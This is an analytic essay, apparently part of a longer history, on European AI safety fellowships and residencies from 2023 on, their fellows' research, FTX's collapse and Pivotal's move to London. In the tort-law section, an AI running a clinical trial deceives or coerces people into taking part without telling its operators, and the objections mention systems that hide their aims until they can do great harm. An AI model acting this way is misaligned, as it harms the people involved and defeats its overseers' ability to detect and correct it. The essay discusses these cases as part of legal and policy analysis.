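### What happened in 2023 and afterwards

Shortly before the season, Epistea said in its call for short-term visitors that it was preparing to welcome 30 residents, the most it had planned for. It had no money to support other visitors but would host them at Fixed Point until the season ended on 15 December. *Prague Czech Republic ACX Meetups Everywhere Fall 2023* (2023) invited readers of Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, to meet at the house that autumn.

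Epistea does not seem to have published a review of the 2023 season, so it is unclear whether all 30 residents came, how many received a stipend, how often they saw their mentors, or whether the teams worked better than the previous year's individual residencies. The programme had just changed its subject, format and funding, so even a short list of what had gone wrong would have been useful to anyone planning something similar.

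There appears to have been no later season, and Epistea has apparently given no public reason. The fate of Fixed Point is also uncertain. *Prague Czech Republic ACX Meetups Everywhere Fall 2024* (2024) directed the same blog's readers to the Dharmasala teahouse, the site of the old coworking space. The meetup's contact, Jiří Nádvorník, had helped to organise the 2022 season and would have known about Fixed Point. He may have gone back to the teahouse because Fixed Point had closed, but a meetup can change venue for many reasons.

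A lack of money is the most likely reason the season ended. Epistea had no long-term funder, the house needed a large monthly income, and the organisers had announced the second residency without knowing whether they could pay for it. Exhaustion may have contributed, as it did after the first AI Safety Camp. Kotíková had spoken about how much emotional work it takes to look after a constantly changing group, and about organisers' need for rest. The organisers may also have judged the results too modest for the effort. Nothing they have published shows which of these explanations is right.

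Epistea itself continued to operate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists it as the recipient of grants totalling $774,000 for four other organisations, including $505,000 for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, and $64,000 for the alignment group in Prague.

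## What the fellows and residents of 2021 to 2023 produced

PIBBSS's organisers described what each of the 18 fellows in the 2023 cohort had worked on. The projects had little in common. A law professor wanted AI companies to pay for disasters that nearly happened, another fellow simulated how neural networks learn, and a third built artificial agents that work out a community's rules by watching it.

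### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

Before the fellowship, Gabriel Weil taught tort law and worked mostly on climate policy. Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. It lets someone hit by a careless driver sue for the cost of the injury, and the prospect of paying gives drivers a reason to be careful. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) asked how liability could give the same reason to companies whose AI systems might cause a catastrophe.

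Nobody could sue after human extinction, but liability also has limits in much smaller disasters, because once the damages bankrupt a company, it pays nothing more however much worse the harm is. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on an AI safety research podcast, Weil said that insurance policies tend to top out at about $10 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. A company that killed a million people would go bankrupt and leave most of the harm unpaid.

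Weil gave the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system that also has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company expects to gain $50 billion. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $80 billion. The company therefore has a financial reason to take a gamble that is bad for the world, even without counting future generations.

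Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, struggles to recruit patients honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking part without telling its operators. Some participants fall ill and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but a system that would do this might have done something far worse in another setting. The court would therefore add punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victims' losses, to reflect the catastrophe the company had risked.

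An example with invented numbers shows how large the added damages must be. Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of unrecoverable harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident whose victims can sue. If the court adds $10 million in damages after that accident, the company can expect to pay only $100,000 on average. For that average to reach $10 million, the court must add $1 billion.

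Weil's example leaves out this last step. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he supposes that 100 trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm and that the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion, so each participant gets $20 million in punitive damages. The $2 billion total is right only if such an accident was certain to happen. If its chance was 10%, the company would have expected to pay $200 million for a risk with an expected harm of $2 billion.

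His formula can give either answer. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) sets a plaintiff's punitive damages, S, as follows:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could recover, CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total recoverable harm. Weil defines CT as the harm the company should have expected, but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did. In the invented example, if the accident does $50 million of harm to a single plaintiff, the expected harm was 1% of that, or $500,000. Using the expected harm as CT gives punitive damages of $1 billion, while using the actual harm gives $10 million. The first reading fits his stated aim that developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

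The last part of the formula compares accidents by how closely they are related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected harm from an accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP over all recoverable harms. Damages are therefore highest for accidents that a company could best have prevented by making the system safer in general. Weil was thinking of a company that finds signs of misalignment before release and has to choose between patching the visible fault cheaply and waiting a long time for better tools.

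### Objections to the proposal

The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first, as Weil accepts. An AI system that behaves well until it can do enormous harm would produce no lawsuits before then, so a company that expected this would not be deterred by the prospect of them. Weil sees no strong reason to think this likely, but it is a serious weakness because many AI safety researchers worry most about systems that hide their aims. A company might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil's formula discourages this only up to a point, since it cannot set damages for an accident that never happens.

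The damages may also be too large to collect. By the arithmetic above, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean damages of $80 billion, eight times what Weil says insurance usually covers, even before any increase for the accidents that don't happen. Only a few very large companies could pay. Weil would therefore require developers to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities increase. A company could release a system only if an insurer or its investors agreed to cover the risk. This would also restrain managers who don't believe in the danger, because the insurer would make its own estimate. The insurance requirement might well do more for safety than the punitive damages, but it is closer to licensing than to ordinary tort law, and Weil concedes that it is "a bit of a hybrid".

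American law is another obstacle. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) explains that courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that did not occur. Courts are also reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensation, and in Weil's clinical trial example they are 200 times as large. Even ordinary compensation is hard to get, because a victim has to prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution the company failed to take, and not building the system doesn't count as one. Weil would solve this with strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities and could extend it to advanced AI. He thinks the change to punitive damages would probably need legislation.

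A jury then has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects these estimates to vary so much that companies may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Robin Hanson, who had earlier suggested a similar kind of liability in a blog post, wanted to limit juries' discretion with a fixed formula based on a checklist of warning signs. Weil thought the formula arbitrary. He thinks juries' errors matter little as long as they are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. He adds that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and before any system has failed.

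That is a good reply to people who prefer detailed safety rules, but Trout's alternative is harder to dismiss. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts that rewards honest answers. They would owe the fee whether or not anything went wrong, so the scheme would not depend on a smaller accident happening. But the experts would have to put a price on the danger when they knew least about it, whereas a jury would at least know how one system had failed.

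Legislators have taken up the simpler half of Weil's proposal. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) quotes him in support of a bill to make developers liable for accidental harm to people who were not using the system. The bill would not have imposed strict liability, because developers could avoid liability by showing that the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same task. The announcement does not mention punitive damages. On 27 February 2026, Lauren Carson, one of the sponsors, introduced another bill on liability for injuries by AI, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), which went to the House Judiciary Committee.

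Weil presented the whole proposal at Harvard the same day, according to Harvard College (2026). He was still calling for changes to the law eight months later, when he published *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026).

### Where training gets stuck

Guillaume Corlouer studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. SGD uses a small random batch of examples to estimate which way to move the parameters, takes a short step in that direction, and repeats with another batch. The direction varies slightly from step to step because each batch gives a different estimate.

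Many settings of the parameters may give the same low error on the training data but behave differently on new data, so it matters which of them SGD finds. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory answers the related question of which settings a Bayesian learner favors. Such a learner gives every setting a probability and revises the probabilities as data come in. As the data grow, the probability concentrates on the most degenerate of the equally good settings, roughly the one where small changes to the parameters raise the error least.

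A landscape with one parameter, w, shows what "flattest" means. If the error is w², the settings with an error below 0.0001 run from −0.01 to 0.01. If it is w⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, a range ten times as wide. The width shrinks with the square root of the error limit in the first case and with its fourth root in the second. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work in the field, calls these exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, learning coefficients. A lower coefficient means more low-error settings close together.

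Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, which takes far too much computation for large networks. Some researchers nevertheless hope to use the theory to understand how networks develop during training, which is easier to justify if SGD ends up in the same places as a Bayesian learner. Corlouer tested this in models with one or two parameters, where he could work out the Bayesian answer and compare it with many runs of SGD from random starting points.

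SGD and a Bayesian learner sometimes agreed. In a landscape with one sharp valley and one flat one, SGD escaped the sharp valley for the flat one, provided its steps were large enough. But when both valleys were flat and one was flatter, no run that started in the less flat valley got out during the simulation, whereas a Bayesian learner would have moved all its confidence to the flatter one.

The two-parameter models showed more clearly why this happens. Corlouer used a long valley with a level floor and one point that was flatter than the rest. When the valley had ordinary curved sides, random differences between batches repeatedly pushed SGD a little way up them. From there the slope led towards the flattest point, and SGD zigzagged along the valley until it got close. When the sides were very flat near the floor, SGD stopped where it reached the floor, even though no barrier was in its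 way.

Corlouer's *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* explains this with a short proof. For models of this type, the randomness in SGD's steps near a low point is proportional to the curvature of the landscape. In a flat direction, SGD therefore has almost no slope to follow and almost no randomness to move it. A Bayesian learner doesn't have this problem because it compares all the settings at once instead of moving between them.

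A network with billions of parameters may behave differently from a model with two, because it has many more directions in which to escape and developers usually stop training a large language model before it converges. The proof also covers only models whose output is linear in the input data, which excludes most neural networks. A run that looks stuck might move on in a much longer simulation. The result is a counterexample to the idea that SGD always chooses what a Bayesian learner would, but it doesn't measure how often the two differ in practice.

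Mathematicians were still working on the question in 2026. *Math for AI safety* lists it as a central open problem. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, treated long runs of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They concluded that, with reasonable settings, if SGD settles locally, the places where it settles follow a modified version of the Bayesian distribution. This does not necessarily contradict Corlouer's results, because some of his runs stopped well short of the point the theory favours. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) addresses the problem for very small steps, using idealised models of SGD's randomness. The later work suggests that Corlouer picked a good question, but it is not evidence that his experiments influenced the answers.

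### Agents that learn the rules by watching

Ninell Oldenburg wanted to build AI agents that can join a community and pick up its unwritten rules, as people do. Such an agent could serve its user while respecting other people's interests. Earlier systems had learned rules through trial, error and punishment, which took millions of steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, instead tried letting the agent work out the rules by reasoning about what it saw.

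Their agents live in a simple simulated world with apple trees and a river. They benefit from eating apples, but the apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many or let the river get polluted. Three experienced agents follow five rules. For example, they don't take apples from someone else's territory, and those whose job is to clean the river do so when it is more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watches them and considers 68 possible rules.

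The newcomer assumes that the others share one set of rules and otherwise act in their own interest. If an agent walks past apples it would have gained from eating, that is therefore evidence of a rule against taking them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the newcomer starts with 5% confidence in such a rule, and that an agent would leave the apples alone 90% of the time with the rule and 30% of the time without it. Seeing this once raises the newcomer's confidence to about 14%, three times to 59% and five times to 93%. Assuming shared rules saves a great deal of work, because evidence from every agent counts towards the same conclusion.

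The newcomer learned most of the rules in 300 steps or fewer. By the end it had found 83% of the rules in force, but only 32% of those it had accepted were real, so it accepted roughly 13 rules when there were five. Some of the extra rules were harmless variations, such as cleaning the river at 40% pollution as well as at 30%. Others came from coincidences. For example, the cleaner never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer concluded that nobody was allowed to move when it was.

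The newcomer also tended to conclude that one real rule didn't exist. Farmers were supposed to pay the cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. This mistake seems worse than being too cautious about apples, because an AI system that made it among people would treat any duty that is hard to fulfil as optional.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also let agents die and replaced them with newcomers. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties such as cleaning the river sometimes disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. Only two of the six agents had any given job, so a newcomer had few examples to learn from. In another experiment, three agents that started with no firm beliefs about the rules came to agree on some. Many of these rules served no purpose, probably because the agents were built to dislike breaking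 any rule they believed in.

That design choice is the main limit on the work's use for AI safety, because the agents learn only what the rules are, and the researchers build in the motivation to obey them. Many of the worst scenarios involve a system that understands the rules and breaks them when it can get away with it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that they left motivation aside, and suggest adding punishment for agents that lack it. They presented the paper at a conference on multi-agent systems in May 2024, less than a year after the fellowship began.

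### Ants, updateless decisions and the 2022 cohort

Martín Soto worked on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose someone tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they give you $10,000, but only if they predicted that you would pay on tails. An updateless agent pays even after seeing tails, when paying seems pointless, because before the toss it would have wanted to be the kind of agent that pays.

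Soto studied cases where the uncertainty is about logic or mathematics, for example if the deal depends on a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent has to calculate to plan at all, but calculating also tells it things that an updateless agent is supposed to set aside. According to PIBBSS, Soto found a procedure with many of the desired properties but without some important ones, and worked out which properties conflict. PIBBSS counted the work among the highlights of the summer. The research is far from any system in use, and its value depends on whether advanced AI will face choices of this sort.

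Other projects started from the fellow's own science, as PIBBSS had intended. Matthew Lutz had studied army ants, whose colonies do things that no single ant could plan. He ran experiments to find out whether groups of language models can also do things that a single, more capable model can't. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier tested whether language models can recognise text they have written, which could matter if one copy of a model has to check another's work.

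Less of the 2022 cohort's work is public, but one team posted two updates on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, according to PIBBSS. The team described goal-directed behaviour with the mathematics of dynamical systems, which deals with how a system's state changes over time. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, and a thermostat brings a room back to the same temperature, but neither has a mind. A theory of goals therefore has to explain what an intelligent agent does beyond returning to one state after a disturbance.

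Some of the 2022 fellows' projects were not meant to become research papers. Three fellows were writing an introduction to AI risk for physicists and biologists. Another was organising a workshop on AI risk for a 2023 conference on artificial life, and PIBBSS later reported that the workshop took place and led to promising contacts.

### CHERI and the Prague residencies

It is unclear how many of CHERI's fellows or Epistea's residents published their work. Benedikt Schmidt's essay on ambiguity aversion, people's tendency to avoid options whose odds they don't know, may be an example from CHERI's first summer.

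CHERI's fellows are hard to trace, partly because of its name. Someone whose paper took two years to appear might thank the programme as CHERI, the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative or Pivotal, or might thank only their mentor. CHERI is also the name of a computer-security technology, so searching for it returns many papers on processors. Many fellows were students, who may have turned a summer project into part of a thesis that few people outside their university will read.

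Even a complete list of publications would give a misleading picture of what the Prague residents produced. It would leave out anyone who used the 2022 residency to make a big decision, and the 2023 teams' finished work might have been a training exercise or a piece of software rather than a paper.

The PIBBSS count depends on what qualifies and when it is taken. Nearly all the 2023 fellows submitted written work, but the organisers' list marked only Weil's paper as published. Adding Oldenburg's conference paper and Corlouer's post brings the total to at least three, and including recorded symposium talks would raise it further. These counts are a poor guide to quality, since a cohort that published 18 weak posts would score higher than one that produced only Weil's paper.

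### How much of the work belongs to the programme?

Weil's paper is the strongest case for crediting PIBBSS. He had known about AI risk for more than a decade through the effective altruism and rationality communities, but had thought of it as a technical problem with no obvious role for him. He began to reconsider in the year or two before the fellowship. PIBBSS then gave him six weeks in Prague among people working on related questions and a mentor, Alan Chan of the Canadian AI institute Mila, who helped him with the technical side. Weil told AXRP that this was how he came to work on the subject.

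The fellowship probably led Weil to write the paper sooner, perhaps much sooner. He already taught tort law and says it was natural to ask what it could do about AI risk, so he might have written the paper anyway. But a professor with an established subject can put off such a question for years, and a summer with a stipend and a mentor is a good reason to take it up. By February 2026 Weil was on the board of PIBBSS's parent organisation, so he is no longer neutral about the fellowship's value. His account is still more useful than most testimonials because it describes what he was doing before and what changed.

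Weil also spent about six months on the paper, finishing the draft in January 2024, four months after the fellowship ended. PIBBSS did not pay for all of that time, and Touro, the law school that employed him, presumably supported much of it. His work with legislators came later. Any credit PIBBSS deserves for the Rhode Island bills is for helping to change what Weil works on, not for anything he finished that summer.

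Credit for Corlouer's experiments is more divided, since he thanks the 2023 fellowship, a PIBBSS post in 2024 and a separate donor who supported him in between. He also had ties to PIBBSS before he became a fellow, as it had thanked him for helping with its 2022 programme. The clearest sign that the cohort itself mattered is his thanks to Nischal Mainali, another 2023 fellow, for productive discussions. Mainali was using methods from neuroscience to study language models, and the two might not have met without the fellowship.

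Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan thank PIBBSS for funding "parts of this project". Zhi-Xuan also held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, so both programmes could list the paper among their results, and a total across all AI safety programmes would then count it twice. Dividing the credit in proportion to what each programme paid would avoid this, but would understate a small grant that allowed a project to start and overstate a large one to someone who already had enough money.

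Publication lists can also leave out work that mattered. One mentor in 2023 said their fellow had taught them a theorem about when an agent will want to keep its own way of making decisions. The theorem may have changed the mentor's research even if the proof was never published. Some 2022 projects only informed a mentor's research, and any benefit from them would appear, if at all, in other people's papers.

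## From 2023: the Swiss fellowship leaves for London, and what the continent has had since

For most of 2022, FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the newest large donor to AI safety and one of the quickest to approve funding. When FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, CHERI, PIBBSS and the Cambridge and Stanford fellowships had finished their 2022 programmes, and only the Prague Fall Season was still running. The collapse therefore mainly damaged plans for 2023.

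### What FTX had been paying for

Much of this money came through the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, which launched in late February 2022. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) reports that by the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. That is almost four times what the LTFF paid out in nine years. AI accounted for 76 of the grants and about $20 million.

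The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about. Its staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and usually approved them within 72 hours. Like summer fellowships, more than 20 of the fund's grants, of $3,000 to $20,000 each, paid promising university students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety. A student with such a grant could manage without CHERI's stipend but didn't get a cohort.

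*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article from the month after the collapse, repeats a much larger figure from the New York Times, which reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Most of that was probably FTX's investment of about $500 million in the AI company Anthropic, so the figure is a poor guide to what small training programmes lost.

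Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that the fund's staff had resigned over possible "deception or dishonesty". Organisations with FTX grants would probably never get the money they were still waiting for, and they might have to return what they had already received. The administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made before it failed (a "clawback") and share the money among its creditors.

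### Who depended on it

AI Safety Camp is the only one of these programmes that was clearly affected by FTX's collapse. *FTX grants*, a list of 112 of the Future Fund's public grants, includes $290,000 for the camp, partly for its two directors' salaries and partly for logistics at its in-person event. After the collapse, the organisers froze $255,000 in case of a clawback. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, their later appeal for donations, they froze a year's salary for three staff in June 2023, their operations coordinator had to leave, and the two remaining organisers ran the next camp as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but only for participants' stipends.

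The camp at Louti in October 2022 was the last in-person edition. The organisers said they might restart the format if they raised enough money, and were waiting for an outside evaluation of how online and in-person camps compared. FTX had agreed to help pay for a physical camp, and no other donor replaced it. Cost might have kept the camp online anyway, but this is the clearest loss to continental Europe from FTX's collapse.

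The camp also had difficulty with other funders. An evaluator for both the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund told the organisers that most of their latest projects didn't greatly interest him. In early 2023 the organisers asked Open Philanthropy to replace the FTX money, without success. Remmelt Ellen, one of the two organisers, thought the camp didn't fit Open Philanthropy's programmes, partly because it didn't select heavily for "highly promising" young people. Ellen had also criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting AI companies, and admitted that this hadn't helped.

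CHERI, PIBBSS and Epistea do not appear in *FTX grants*. They could still have received money from the fund, because the list covers fewer than half of the grants made by June, but no evidence connects CHERI or PIBBSS with FTX.

Epistea's case is less clear. *A New Model for Global Community Building*, a summary of a talk about the Prague Fall Season, mentions the FTX Foundation as an early funding opportunity but does not show that the foundation paid for anything. Epistea was short of money in 2023, which could have been because it lost a large donor or because it never had one.

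The list also includes several European organisations that did not run summer fellowships. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works with the United Nations from Geneva, received $820,000. An effective altruism office in Zurich received $52,000 for a year's rent and furniture. EffiSciences, which promotes research on AI safety and other global problems among French students and academics, received $135,000. A fellow in Switzerland or France might have met people from these groups. The list doesn't show whether the Swiss groups had to cut back after November 2022. If they did, the collapse also weakened the local network that CHERI soon described as too small.

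The remaining funders now also heard from organisations that would otherwise have applied to FTX. Open Philanthropy became even more important because nobody else could give on its scale. It had turned down AI Safety Camp, but in May 2023 it decided to support CHERI.

### Eight weeks in Geneva

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $286,500 to CHERI's summer fellowship. This was more than six times what the LTFF had given for the first summer, so CHERI was not short of money in the way AI Safety Camp was.

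The third fellowship ran entirely in person from 3 July to 27 August 2023. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (2023) preferred applicants interested in governance but also expected several fellows to do technical work.

CHERI's call for applications did not name the policy organisations it had links with. The Simon Institute is a likely one, and the United Nations has its European headquarters in Geneva. A fellow studying how countries might agree on limits for AI could find the city's diplomats more useful than another group of machine-learning researchers. The location would have been much less useful to a fellow studying neural networks.

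CHERI expected to announce its decisions by 28 April, giving successful applicants a little over nine weeks' notice before the start, compared with about six for Epistea's residents that autumn.

CHERI does not seem to have published the size of the cohort, but Pivotal's later figures allow a rough estimate. Pivotal counted 129 alumni from its first seven cohorts, including 21 from 2022 and 15 from 2024. If the first summer had 10 to 14 students, the other four cohorts had 79 to 83 fellows in total, or about 20 each. Three of those four were in London, and if they were larger than average, the Geneva cohort was smaller. It could plausibly have had about 20 fellows, or only 10.

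The mentors are also hard to identify. In its 2024 announcement, Pivotal described them as experienced researchers and policymakers. The policymakers may have joined through the Geneva programme, given its emphasis on governance, but the announcement doesn't give the date they joined.

There also seems to be no public review of the summer, which is a pity because it was the best test of what Switzerland could offer that London could not. CHERI could have asked its governance fellows whether they had met people at policy organisations and whether those meetings changed their projects or led to jobs. Without their answers, it is difficult to judge what the fellowship lost by leaving a few months later.

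### A new name and a shared office

CHERI still used its old name when it advertised for research managers for the 2024 fellowship. The advertisement, listed among Tilman Räuker's posts, named biosecurity, AI governance and technical AI safety as the main research areas. Nuclear war and climate change, which fellows could study in 2022, were no longer among them.

By the time it invited applications from fellows, the organisation had renamed itself Pivotal Research because, it said, it no longer operated only in Switzerland. Naomi Nederlof stepped down as director and became an adviser. Tobias Häberli, who had run CHERI's programmes, and Räuker became co-directors. Räuker had previously managed technical AI safety research at ERA, the Cambridge fellowship.

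The first London fellowship ran for nine weeks, from 1 July to 30 August 2024. Fellows received £5,000, help with travel and accommodation, and free lunch and dinner on weekdays. The stipend came to about £560 (roughly $700) a week, slightly less than CHERI had paid in 2022, though the meals probably made up the difference. Fellows still looked for a mentor only after getting a place.

Fellows worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that PIBBSS's fellows also used that summer. Its other users included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and the extension phase of MATS. Fellows could ask people over lunch what it was like to work for an AI safety organisation, rather than having to arrange a call as they would have in Geneva.

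Open Philanthropy paid for this too. Its *Pivotal Research Summer Research Fellowship 2024* records a grant of CHF 354,860 (about $395,600 at the time), and Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)* dates the award to March 2024. If the whole grant went on that summer, it came to about $26,000 for each of the 15 fellows. Stipends would have taken only about a quarter of that, and the rest would have gone on staff, housing, travel, food and desks.

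### Why the fellowship moved

The announcement did not explain the choice of London, and a reader asked about it in the comments. The reader saw advantages in being close to other projects, but suggested that another fellowship might add less in London, which already had such programmes, than in mainland Europe, which had few.

The organisers replied that they largely agreed with these points, and that they had moved the fellowship mainly because Switzerland had a comparatively small network of people working on global catastrophic risks. They wanted fellows to spend the summer among many other researchers. Running fellowships outside the established hubs had also convinced them that a fellowship is not a good way to build a new hub, because it lasts for a season and cannot keep people in the city afterwards. They added that only the fellowship had moved, not the whole organisation.

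The account is believable, partly because it acknowledges a real drawback. It also fits Gooen's 2021 remark that researchers who came to Geneva tended to leave. PIBBSS gave a similar reason for choosing the same office that summer, but the two organisations know each other and may simply share an opinion.

Another London programme, the Center on Long-Term Risk's two-month summer fellowship, has run every year since 2020. The center studies how to prevent extreme suffering in the long-term future. According to *Summer Research Fellowship*, most of the researchers the center hired over the last four years had been fellows. It can keep good fellows because it employs researchers all year, whereas CHERI trained people for jobs at other organisations, mostly abroad.

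This suggests that a fellowship can help build a hub if a research organisation runs it. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague and the Simon Institute in Geneva were candidates. Each would have needed money for salaries as well as stipends, and a fellowship that mainly recruits for one small employer can't place many people. Still, the organisers' argument is a stronger case against running a fellowship without such an organisation than against running one in Switzerland.

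Some other explanations are weaker. Lack of money is unlikely to be the reason, since Open Philanthropy supported both the last summer in Geneva and the first in London. The move didn't obviously save money either, because both cities are expensive and the London grant was larger, though the cohorts may have differed in size.

Open Philanthropy might have preferred London, and an organisation that gets most of its money from one donor has good reason to consider that donor's preferences. Ellen had heard that another, unnamed training organisation had to adopt research topics favoured by Open Philanthropy's staff, but this is hearsay and doesn't concern location. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its grants to the fellowship don't mention location as a reason.

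Visa rules, if anything, favoured staying in Switzerland. Citizens of EU countries can work there for a few months with little paperwork, but since Brexit they have generally needed a visa for paid work in Britain. The difference was probably smaller for applicants from India or Brazil, who would need permission to work in either country.

A wish for more applicants is harder to rule out as a reason for the move. CHERI had about 80 applicants in 2022. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli et al., 2026) describes a cohort of about 25 and an acceptance rate of around 3%, which together imply more than 800 applicants. London must have attracted some of them, but interest in AI safety grew greatly between 2022 and 2026, and a fellowship in Geneva would also have received many more applications. The organisers did not mention applicants when they explained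 the move.

Whether the move was a good idea depends on who the fellowship was for. A fellow who already wants to work in AI safety probably gains from nine weeks at LISA, where they can meet possible employers. But most of CHERI's newcomers in 2022 had found it through Swiss university newsletters. A biology student in Lausanne who is mildly curious about existential risk might spend a summer in Geneva, but is less likely to compete for a place in London. Pivotal still welcomed beginners, but students like this may not hear about it.

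The organisers still saw value in having programmes in more than one city and were considering future projects outside the established hubs. Pivotal's next separate fellowship, on defence against pandemics, was also in London.

### Pivotal in London since 2024

Pivotal stopped being only a summer programme when it added a cohort in the first quarter of 2025. By April 2026 it had run seven cohorts, including the three in Switzerland. The table lists the last Swiss cohort and those that followed.

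| Dates | Place | Length | Stipend | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July–27 August 2023 | Geneva | 8 weeks | – | Global catastrophic risks, especially governance |
| 1 July–30 August 2024 | London | 9 weeks | £5,000 | Technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity |
| First quarter of 2025 | London | – | – | – |
| 30 June–29 August 2025 | London | 9 weeks | – | Technical AI safety, AI governance, risks where AI and biology meet |
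| 9 February–10 April 2026 | London | 9 weeks | £6,000–£8,000 | AI safety and governance |
| 29 June–28 August 2026 | London | 9 weeks | £6,000 or £8,000 | AI safety |
| From 18 January 2027 | London | Over 15 weeks | – | AI safety |

Open Philanthropy increased its support as the programme grew. Its *Pivotal Research Research Fellowships* records a further grant of £663,000 (about $836,500). By 2026 Pivotal paid senior fellows £8,000 and others £6,000, plus £2,000 towards housing for anyone who didn't already live in London. The Center on Long-Term Risk pays a salary of £4,925 a month, compared with roughly £2,900 for a non-senior Pivotal fellow, excluding housing money.

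Selection has centered on mentors since summer 2025. Häberli and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a strong match with a particular mentor can often matter more than an applicant's overall background. This helps beginners who don't yet know which questions are worth asking less than it helps people with unusual careers whose interests closely match a mentor's.

The change may also have given London an advantage the organisers did not anticipate in 2024, when they expected most conversations with mentors to happen online. Pivotal's mentors in 2026 included researchers at Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, all of which have offices in London. Fellows there can meet local mentors, and perhaps their colleagues, in person. Other mentors came from organisations elsewhere, such as Redwood Research in California, so not every fellow benefits.

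Each application takes less time than it did, but there are far more applicants, which can offset most of the time saved. Pivotal expects most people to finish the main form within an hour and to spend 15 to 30 minutes on the extra section for each mentor. It shortened the application after publishing a simple calculator to help people decide whether applying was worth their time, which showed that the time required was a major drawback for many of them. With about 33 applicants for every place, an hour and a quarter each comes to some 40 hours of applicants' time per fellow, not counting interviews or work tasks. The Cambridge fellowship's much longer form took about 54 hours per place in 2022.

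Fellows increasingly stay on after the programme. Tobias H reported that about 70% of recent fellows had continued on funded extensions of up to six months. Pivotal accepted 90% of extension requests in early 2026, but that figure leaves out fellows who didn't ask for one. Extensions probably do more than anything else to make up for the short programme, and they give fellows time to finish a paper or look for a job while they still have a desk.

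They also weaken one of the reasons for leaving Switzerland. In 2024 the organisers said that fellowships were too seasonal to build a hub. With two cohorts a year and six-month extensions, Pivotal can now have researchers in its office almost all year. Fellows whose programme ended in April 2026 could have stayed until October, when many of the summer cohort would still have been there. A similar programme in Zurich would have had a better chance of creating a lasting community than CHERI's eight-week summers did, but it would have been much more expensive, and its fellows would still have had few local employers afterwards.

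The longer programme is harder to combine with a degree. Swiss students could do CHERI during the summer holidays without missing any teaching. The February to April 2026 cohort fell during term at most European universities, and fellows who start on 18 January 2027 will be in London until at least early May. Some doctoral students can arrange this, and others can take a semester off. A summer cohort is still easier for people who only want to find out whether they like research, since they may not want to make such arrangements.

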